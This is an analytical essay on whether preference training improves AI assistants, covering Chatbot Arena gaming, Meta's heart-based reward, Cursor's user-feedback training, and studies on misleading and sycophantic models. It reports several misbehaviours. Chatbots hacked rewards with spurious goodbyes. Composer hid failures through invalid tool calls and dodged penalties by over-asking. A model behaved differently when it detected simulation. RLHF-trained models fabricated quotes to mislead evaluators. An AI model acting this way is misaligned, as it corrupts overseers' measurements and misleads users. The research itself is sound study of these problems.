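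Testing a model with different judges from those whose preferences trained it makes the test less circular. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, and the second group of annotators shared the first group's preference for it. But both groups came from the same suppliers and did the same job. A machine judge may be no more independent, since Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it.

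### Voting by the public

Members of the public who write their own prompts and follow no company's instructions should be a harder test. Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, has collected their votes since 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength for each AI model instead of one for each answer, and converts the strengths into scores. The scores account for the strength of each model's opponents, so a model can't rank higher just by beating weak ones. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

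*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies could exploit this system because LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names without publishing every score. The researchers counted 27 such models from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The AI company Cohere, whose own models are ranked on the site, led the research.

Testing many versions of a model helps a company get a high score even if the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance. Cohere entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped. That is true, but a company still benefits from chance if it publishes only the higher score.

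Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing several versions of a model. Singh and colleagues give two figures for the same simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. These can't both be right, since testing more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's win rate from 50% to 52% against an equal opponent, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also says that any developer may test several versions, and it promised to mark some scores as provisional until a released model has collected enough new votes.

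Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but preserve differences that voters respond to. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it does depends on how well voters' tastes match customers' needs.

### The chat version of Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, wrote in the launch announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the announcement in *Llama 4*. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena later tested it.

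Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that this one had "Experimental" in its name, but that nothing there indicated to readers that its results didn't apply to the free model. LMArena responded, as quoted in Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks*, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that its reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Al-Dahle also denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test questions.

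The high score probably reflected a real preference among voters for the chat version's answers. The Birchtree post compares such votes to taste tests in which people take one sip each of two colas and pick the sweeter one. Someone who likes the first sip may not want the whole can, just as a user who enjoys one chatty answer may not want fifty in a working day.

LMArena tries to correct for the most obvious features that attract votes. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. The correction adds such features to the scoring formula:

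log odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' strengths, each d is a difference between the two answers, such as in length or number of headings, and each g is a weight learned from the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and writes longer answers. If answers longer by that much win 60% of votes across the whole site anyway, the formula gives A and B the same strength.

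The correction can remove too much or too little. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something the reader needs, and the formula may treat part of that benefit as style. The formula also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured, such as an eager tone.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from the site. As that share rose, the win rate against another small model on Arena Hard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam with known answers, did not improve, going from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%.

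LMArena replied that Arena Hard uses fixed questions and a machine judge, so the result doesn't show that anyone could double their win rate with real voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but training of this kind would probably bring at least some gain on LMArena's site too, because Arena Hard's questions come from the site and its rankings closely match the site's. Real prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

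### Gains that are not circular

To show without circular reasoning that preference training improves an assistant, developers need to find a gain on a test that doesn't depend on preferences like those used in training. They must not have used that test to train the assistant or choose between versions, and the systems they compare should differ only in their preference training.

Bai and colleagues' programming result comes closest to independent evidence that preference training improves models. They compared the same models with and without this training and found that more programs passed their tests with it. Passing a test doesn't depend on crowdworkers' opinions, and the crowdworkers had judged hardly any code. However, the result is old and held only for the larger models.

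InstructGPT's lower rate of invented facts is partly independent of annotators' preferences, because anyone can check a summary against its source. But OpenAI's own annotators did the checking, and some of the improvement over GPT-3 may have come from training on handwritten answers rather than from the preference model. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading and translation, which were also measured without preference ratings.

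In Malik and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning raised scores from 54.1 to about 60 on tests separate from the preference data. But the researchers reported the best version from each of several training runs, so a team should expect somewhat smaller gains. Their best-of-16 result is stronger evidence on maths and programming, where more accurate reward models more often picked correct answers.

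The improvements from HelpSteer3-Preference don't meet the standard because they depend on machine judges' preferences. A high rank on Chatbot Arena doesn't meet it either. The results that do meet it mostly concern questions whose answers software can check, and a team least needs a preference model for those questions.

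## Training on what customers do

The fourth claim is about a product's users, but most of the win rates that developers cite for it come from annotators and machine judges. A company with a live product can test the claim more directly by watching what users do with the answers. Some companies also train on this behaviour. They choose a signal, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or an edit that a programmer keeps, and treat it as a judgement of the answer.

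### Why companies learn from users

The soup seller knows things about her request that an annotator has to guess, such as whether she is daydreaming or plans to quit her job on Friday. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* to explain why Meta trained its chatbot on users' reactions. They write that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

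Users also bring real tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, trains its programming models largely in simulated sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post, that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect when it is in a simulation, and then behaves differently than it does with customers.

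Product use can generate far more feedback than paid labeling. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT. Cursor's autocomplete feature handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, and users accepted or rejected its suggestions as part of their normal work.

Unlike annotators, most users don't know that they are judging answers. Someone who closes a chat window or deletes a line of code may not be expressing any opinion. To treat the action as a judgement, a company has to assume that people do it more often when an answer is better, or when it is worse, and that the quality of the answer is the reason. A customer might stop writing because a reply solved her problem, or because her train has arrived.

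### Conversations that continue

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this assumption on Chai, an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. The researchers wanted to make these characters more engaging. Because they were aiming for entertainment rather than helpfulness, conversation length is a more natural measure than it would be for an assistant.

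The researchers labelled a reply 1, for engaging, if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. With K set to 2, a conversation with ten replies would supply eight positive examples and two negative ones, because the user sent fewer than two messages after each of the last two replies. The researchers could apply this rule to 50 million partial conversations without hiring anyone. They then trained small reward models to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it.

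The rule marks the last replies in a conversation as dull, whatever made the conversation end. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and enough of them used all 70 in one conversation to produce a visible spike in conversations of that length. The replies just before the limit would be marked as dull even if the user wanted to continue. Such mistakes do less harm in a large dataset, because a daily limit has little to do with what the chatbot wrote. A reply that neatly finishes a story is a harder case, since it causes the ending and may also be the best reply in the conversation.

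Irvine and colleagues used the score for best-of-N sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of four candidate replies at each turn. The chatbot had 6 billion parameters and was trained on novels. They ran A/B tests against the same chatbot without a reward model. The abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest gain for this chatbot in the paper's tables is about 51%. The preprint also has an X in place of some results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

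The researchers then gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and counted how many were still using the app 30 days later. One model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. The table shows changes relative to no reward model, with a margin of about 4.5 points on each retention figure.

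| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Users retained after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three models, the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest gain in retention, and the one that hardly lengthened them had a gain twice as large. The 30% gain in retention therefore didn't come from the 70% gain in length, although the abstract presents them together. People may write more messages because they are enjoying themselves, or because the chatbot has misunderstood them and they have to repeat themselves. Conversations also became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second, even though the delay didn't change the quality of the text.

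The retention result is still the best support in these studies for the fourth claim. The reward models learned from what happened within a conversation, but the test measured something else, which was how many people came back a month later. People returned more often to the chatbot with the higher-scoring replies. For an entertainment app, returning is close to preferring the product. It would mean less for an assistant, because someone who gets good help may not need to return soon. For example, a soup seller who learns from the assistant that she loses a pound on each bowl might fix her prices and have no reason to return for months.

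### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues wanted a signal for Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that choosing a signal often starts with "vibes". They considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which OpenAI has also used for training, and a heart that users can add by holding a finger on a reply.

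To check this, the researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying (the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that the user leaves) were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who already feels positive about AI might both press hearts and stay, without either causing the other.

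Ten percentage points is also a very large change for hearts, which users give to only about 0.1% of messages. A rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would be an increase of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds of staying would rise by only about 0.02%. The analysis suggests that hearts are a good sign, but it doesn't show that getting more of them would noticeably improve retention.

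The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They used a million conversations, of which 100,000 had hearts. They deliberately included extra hearts because a million ordinary messages would have contained only about 1,000. Each example had one reply and no alternative to compare it with, which makes it harder to tell whether the heart was for that reply, an earlier one or the user's own good news. Training on single replies seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers split Anthropic's public comparisons into single labelled answers, and a reward model trained on those was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs.

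P[Love] forecast changes in the live heart rate very well. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot that had already been through A/B tests and calculated each version's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these scores and the changes in heart rate was 0.95. A company with such a score could spot a version that users will like less before releasing it. But none of the ten versions had been trained to raise P[Love], and a score that forecasts well for ordinary models may forecast less well once a model has learned to produce whatever scores highly.

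To test that directly, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training used a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on a safety reward model. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

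| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in live hearts | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase sounds large because hearts are rare. The baseline received about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, and the aggressive version received about 128. At the rates in the table, the aggressive version would also say "bye" in about 2,080 more of every 100,000 replies, or about 74 more for each extra heart.

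The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they leave a pleasant chat. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then led the chatbot to say goodbye even when nobody was leaving. In one example, the user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the user typed gibberish and got a goodbye at every turn. The researchers saw this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version.

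Chai's rule and Meta's hearts treat the end of a conversation in opposite ways, and neither signal depends on whether people found what they came for. A cheerful goodbye that ended the chat would count as a failure on Chai but have an above-average chance of getting a heart at Meta, even if the user had received the same help.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This could matter to the soup seller, because a question about her costs may be the most useful reply. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and replies became more cheerful. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at separating factual answers from non-factual ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

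The reported loss in helpfulness was 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages don't mean much, because the helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and its scores have no fixed zero. If Meta had added 10 to every score, the 16% fall would have become 2%. The difference in score between the baseline and the aggressive version, 0.25, is easier to interpret. If it were the same on every prompt, it would mean that about 56% of annotators preferred the baseline's answer. That loss is modest, but it is an average over all replies, while fewer than 2 in 1,000 received a heart.

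Han and colleagues count it as reward hacking when the chatbot says goodbye to someone who has just said hello, meaning that the behaviour earns a high score without the quality the score is meant to measure. They say that the moderate version struck the better balance. The lower score from an annotator-trained model might only show that annotators and users want different things, since the reason for the project was that annotators don't represent users. That is a fair explanation for differences in tone, but it is less convincing for the goodbyes, and Han and colleagues don't use it to defend them.

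As evidence that people preferred the product, the A/B test is circular in the same way as many win rates, because it counts hearts, the signal that the researchers trained on. The hearts came from real users, which is an improvement on a machine judge, but the published results don't include retention or any other measure of whether people were better off.

The other weakness is that the error bars treat every prompt as independent, although Meta randomly assigned users. Suppose one enthusiast sends 200 messages and gives 20 hearts. Those hearts reflect one person's habits, but the calculation treats them as if they came from 20 people. With a million prompts per version, the aggressive version's 28% gain amounts to about 280 additional hearts, and a few enthusiasts could account for a fair number of them. The published interval for the moderate version runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, so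 it would include zero if the true margin were a tenth wider. The aggressive version's margin would have to be three times as wide to include zero, so its gain is probably real.

### Suggestions that programmers accept

A programmer who accepts a suggested line of code has usually decided to use it, so acceptance is a more plausible sign of quality than a heart. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the feature on these decisions.

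The company could have trained a separate model to predict acceptance and used it to hide weak suggestions. GitHub's Copilot apparently did something similar in 2022, with a formula that took 11 facts about the situation and suppressed suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor chose to change Tab itself. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

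0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had been accepting 25 out of every 100, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75. This is an improvement for people who dislike interruptions if the accepted suggestions were as useful as before, but it doesn't mean that Tab wrote 28% more code that was useful.

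Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, works through whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Most of its training happens before customers use it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on large numbers of simulated tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code. The training also scores the model's behaviour, for example by penalising it for writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. In the real-time training that follows, Jackson and colleagues collect customers' interactions with the current version, turn them into rewards, update the model, run tests to catch obvious damage and release the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

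In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the version trained this way produced edits that stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It was also 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, so readers can't easily judge how much of this could be chance. The increase in speed also makes the other results harder to interpret, because people who wait less may complain less about the same code.

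Edit survival is a more demanding measure than acceptance, since a programmer can accept code and find the bug ten minutes later. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes a related measure, the Keep Rate, which is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. It is still imperfect, because customers may keep bad code that nobody has read or remove good code when they cancel a feature.

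Jackson and colleagues report two ways in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions the model sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to send one when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

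In the other case, Composer learned to ask too many questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. With a reward like Tab's, an edit with a 10% chance of success would earn −0.15 on average, while a question would earn 0. An autocomplete feature should show nothing when it has nothing useful to suggest, but a customer who asks Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed. The share of replies containing edits began to fall, and would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. Training on hearts at Meta had the opposite effect, cutting the number of questions in half.

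### With and without a learned score

Chai and Meta use a learned model to derive the reward from users' behaviour, while Tab's reward comes directly from a rule about what the user did. Jackson and colleagues say they distil interactions into reward signals for Composer, but they don't say whether this involves a learned model. Heule and Katz use a language model to look for signs of satisfaction in users' replies, such as moving on to the next feature, or of failure, such as pasting in an error message. They use the results to measure A/B tests and don't mention using them as a reward.

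A learned preference model can score answers that no user has seen. Chai needed this to choose among four candidate replies, and Meta needed it to compare chatbots on 10,000 prompts before releasing them. Such a model also makes rare signals usable. With one heart per thousand messages, an assistant trained directly on hearts would get no positive feedback on 99.9% of its replies, whereas P[Love] gives every reply a score. Tab can do without such a model because users accept or reject almost every suggestion it makes.

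The direct method has its own drawbacks. The algorithm that trains Tab needs reactions to the current version's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version to customers and wait for their decisions, which took an hour and a half to two hours per step in 2025. The method also gets harder to use as tasks get longer. In its account of training Composer 2.5, Cursor says that a single reward for a session of hundreds of thousands of tokens can show that something went wrong but not reliably where.

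The main benefit of learning directly from users is that the judgements stay current. P[Love] was trained on old conversations, so it would have continued to reward "bye" however irritated users became. If Meta had rewarded new heart reactions instead, the tenth goodbye in a row would presumably have earned none. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in a live product, because real users with work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

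Training on what users do depends on an assumption about what each action means. Removing the learned preference model removes its prediction errors, but the rule that converts behaviour into a number can still be wrong. Cursor was discarding the examples that contained Composer's broken tool calls, so users' reactions to those calls couldn't correct them through the reward. Training directly on new heart reactions from users would probably have stopped the endless goodbyes but still favoured a bubbly tone over a correct answer.

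All three companies were reporting on their own products, and outsiders cannot rerun the A/B tests without access to the users. Chai released its conversations and labels, so others can train similar reward models but cannot repeat the live tests. Meta removed the numbers from its chart of ten chatbots. Cursor's posts are partly advertisements for its editor. Meta and Cursor described their reward hacks in some detail, which makes their reports more credible, though they may have missed others.

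### Learning from what users write next

Users also tell an assistant what they think of an answer in their next message, and researchers can study this without running a product. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. These requests carry more information than a heart reaction because they often state what was missing.

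Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), turns these corrections into comparisons. Suppose the soup seller reads the praise for her plan and writes, "But do the numbers work?" A language model uses her message to rewrite the reply, and training treats the rewrite as better than the original. The researchers also gave the model a summary of each user's apparent preferences, based on earlier conversations, which is one way to avoid averaging the preferences of people who want different things. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% concise ones.

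Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way and had OpenAI's o3 estimate whether each user would prefer its replies or ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. But a version trained on rewrites that ignored the users' feedback won 46.3%, so roughly 14 of the 19.5 points came from rewriting replies and filtering the results, and fewer than 6 from the feedback. Ten people who judged a smaller sample preferred a model trained with RLHI to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, so the overall gain, at least, did not appear only in o3's judgments.

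The raw feedback was also too noisy to use alone. Some users contradicted their earlier requests or asked for something harmful. Without filtering, training on the rewrites improved the win rate by only 2.5 points. When the researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original, along with other poor examples, the improvement was 23.4 points. The method was meant to learn from users instead of annotators, but it depended on a learned preference model to choose which users' corrections to learn from. If that model gives short answers low scores, the filter may discard a rewrite that a user got by asking for a shorter answer.

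The conversations were also stored ones, in which the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on another company's outputs. A user's complaint that an answer was too brief might therefore follow a Llama answer that was already long. Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a live assistant that keeps learning from its own conversations, where each correction would at least be about the reply the user had read.

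## Whether preferred answers are the answers that help

The fifth claim is that the answers people prefer are the ones that help them. To test it, a team has to measure both which answer people choose and how well they do with each one. Choosing takes seconds, but to find out which answer helped, someone has to design a task, recruit people to attempt it and check their results. Most teams collect only the choices and assume that the preferred answers are the ones that help.

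### Choosing a plan and then using one

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether preferred answers are the ones that help. The researchers built a website, Planorama, where 126 people from university courses and online forums answered maths and trivia questions using written plans. A plan lists the steps towards an answer without stating the answer. If the question is where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

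The researchers used 300 questions, half maths and half trivia, that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans. Most users saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They worked through its steps one at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. The data cover 4,388 uses of a plan and 5,584 comparisons.

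The website assigned plans regardless of users' choices, so the researchers could see how users did with plans they had rejected. It also matters that users were predicting which plan would work better for them, not saying which they liked.

### Separating a good plan from a good solver

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Different people therefore used each plan, and a poor plan could look good if strong solvers happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, the chance that a user answers correctly is

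P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when the user has that plan, and γ is how sharply the result depends on skill. This is the Bradley–Terry curve, with a user and a question in place of two answers.

Suppose γ is 1, and one plan gives a question a difficulty of 0 while the other gives it a difficulty of 1. A strong user with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance with the first plan and a 50% chance with the second. For a weak user with a skill of −1, the chances are 27% and 12%. The first plan is better for both users. But if the weak user gets the first plan and the strong user gets the second, a simple average will make the second plan look better.

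A similar equation covers the time users took on correct answers, so β reflects both accuracy and speed. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower β is more helpful. The researchers reached the same conclusion using plain averages of accuracy and time.

### What the choices predicted

The table shows how often each way of choosing between two plans picked the one that helped users more. A tie counts as half a correct choice, and choosing at random would be right half the time.

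| Way of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgement | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Which plan worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models, lowest to highest | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Balepur and colleagues counted 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. Together with the percentages, this count implies that users preferred the more helpful plan in 152 pairs and tied on the other 19.

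The reward models, which all had high scores on RewardBench, were somewhat better at predicting what users preferred (53% to 67% of pairs in maths, 60% to 66% in trivia) than what helped them. The researchers also had GPT-4o carry out the plans as an agent with the same kinds of tools. The reward models picked the plan that worked better for the agent in only 35% to 43% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

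One of the maths questions is about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes four free throws, worth one point each, and five two-pointers, and the task is to find how many three-pointers she averages per game. The first plan works with totals for the season. Subtracting 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers leaves 135 points, which is 45 three-pointers, or three per game. The second plan divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game. Subtracting 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, which is three three-pointers.

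Both plans are correct, and most users preferred the first. But only 30% of the people who used the first plan got the right answer on their first try, compared with 100% of those who used the second. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the first plan because they were familiar with the advice to add before dividing. The second plan keeps the numbers small, which is easy to undervalue before doing the arithmetic.

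Other plans failed in ways that users could hardly have foreseen. One trivia question asked for the notable works of director Andrew Stanton. Users preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that asked for his "major films", but when five people typed the first phrase into the search tool, it sent them to the irrelevant page for *John Carter*. Another plan was sound but required counting the letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six instead of seven. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, and most involved a correct step that a person or the agent had carried out badly. Someone who judges a plan only by whether it is correct will miss this kind of problem.

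### How much of the gap is noise

With 150 pairs per subject, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The 52% for maths is therefore compatible with users doing slightly worse than chance or being right 60% of the time.

The measure of helpfulness is also noisy. Dividing 4,388 uses among 600 plans gives about seven each, although the paper's appendix puts the average at eight or nine. If 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 70% with the other, and seven people try each, the better plan will come out ahead only about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. A user who always knew which plan was better would then score only 66% on this test. On the same assumptions, users who were right 62% of the time would score 54%, which is the average that users actually scored across the two subjects.

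The real ceiling may be higher, because this calculation leaves out some information that speed adds. It may also be lower, because the researchers had asked for plans that were all accurate and fast, so some pairs may hardly have differed. They report clear gaps between the better and worse plans in each pair, but they sorted the plans by their results before measuring the gaps. Sorting that way would show a gap even between two identical plans.

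Two other results suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. First, the agent's success on trivia matched helpfulness 62.7% of the time, well above chance, so helpfulness must have been measurable to some extent. Second, Balepur and colleagues pooled the results across plans and compared people who happened to get the plan they had picked with people who got the one they had rejected. They rarely found a clear difference in accuracy or speed. This comparison doesn't depend on labelling each plan correctly from a handful of uses. It could still miss a small advantage, but users were evidently not good at predicting which plan would help them.

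The study therefore supports the conclusion that people are poor at predicting which of two reasonable plans will work better from reading them. This is narrower than the researchers' claim that the assumption behind preference training "completely fails" for their plans. An assistant's answers can differ much more than two reasonable plans do, and a user would presumably notice a plan that answered the wrong question. But training often depends on choices between two reasonable answers, particularly once few of the assistant's answers are obviously bad.

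### Programmers and the suggestions they accept

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared preferences with performance in programming. They gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Each person had either no AI help or one of seven assistants, which offered suggestions in the editor or answered questions in a chat window. Without help, a task took 400 seconds on average. The table covers the three models offered in both forms.

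| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

The larger CodeLlama saved people time and the smaller one didn't, but people rated the larger one lower. Some users complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the rest of their code or were in the wrong programming language, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. A programmer can dismiss a useless suggestion quickly, so a few good ones may save more time than the bad ones waste, even if people mainly remember the bad ones.

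Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, which is a lot to infer from three models. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the preference and performance rankings disagree only about the two CodeLlama models. The difference in their acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in speed is stronger, at least in the chat version, where people with the larger model finished tasks about 23% faster (with an uncertainty range of 3% to 39%). No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

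The models did rank in the expected order when the researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. The result gives some support to tracking whether edits survive, as companies such as Cursor do, although a minute is short compared with how long a program is used.

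### Approving wrong answers

A preference can also be wrong because the judge believes something false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on preference scores, then measured how often people thought the models' answers were correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the story, but only three minutes to decide whether the model was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so few people could have read one in that time.

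After a model was trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, people approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model made up quotations from the story it was asked about or picked out the few details that supported a wrong answer.

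Wen and colleagues found a similar change in programming, where approval rose by 14.3 points. They didn't use a learned preference model for this task. Their evaluators usually tested a program on two or three simple cases, so the researchers rewarded the assistant for passing the two easiest tests. It learned to write less readable programs that passed the evaluators' checks but failed harder tests.

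Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the experiment after examining its code. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that during training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, and the reward model saw none of the story. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and a model without that information can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

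Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the assistant and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement. They reproduced only the version with the Arena reward model and didn't repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether evaluators would have accepted more of the remaining wrong answers. Wen and colleagues replied that people really do evaluate answers with limited information, but their paper hadn't mentioned that the stories were shortened.

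The challenge undermines the claim that ordinary preference training produces misleading models, but not the finding that evaluators made mistakes with the whole story in front of them. When a model argues well for a wrong answer, people in a hurry approve it more often, so their approval is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

### Flattery and its effects

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examines a choice much like the soup seller's between praise and a candid answer. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The researchers first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

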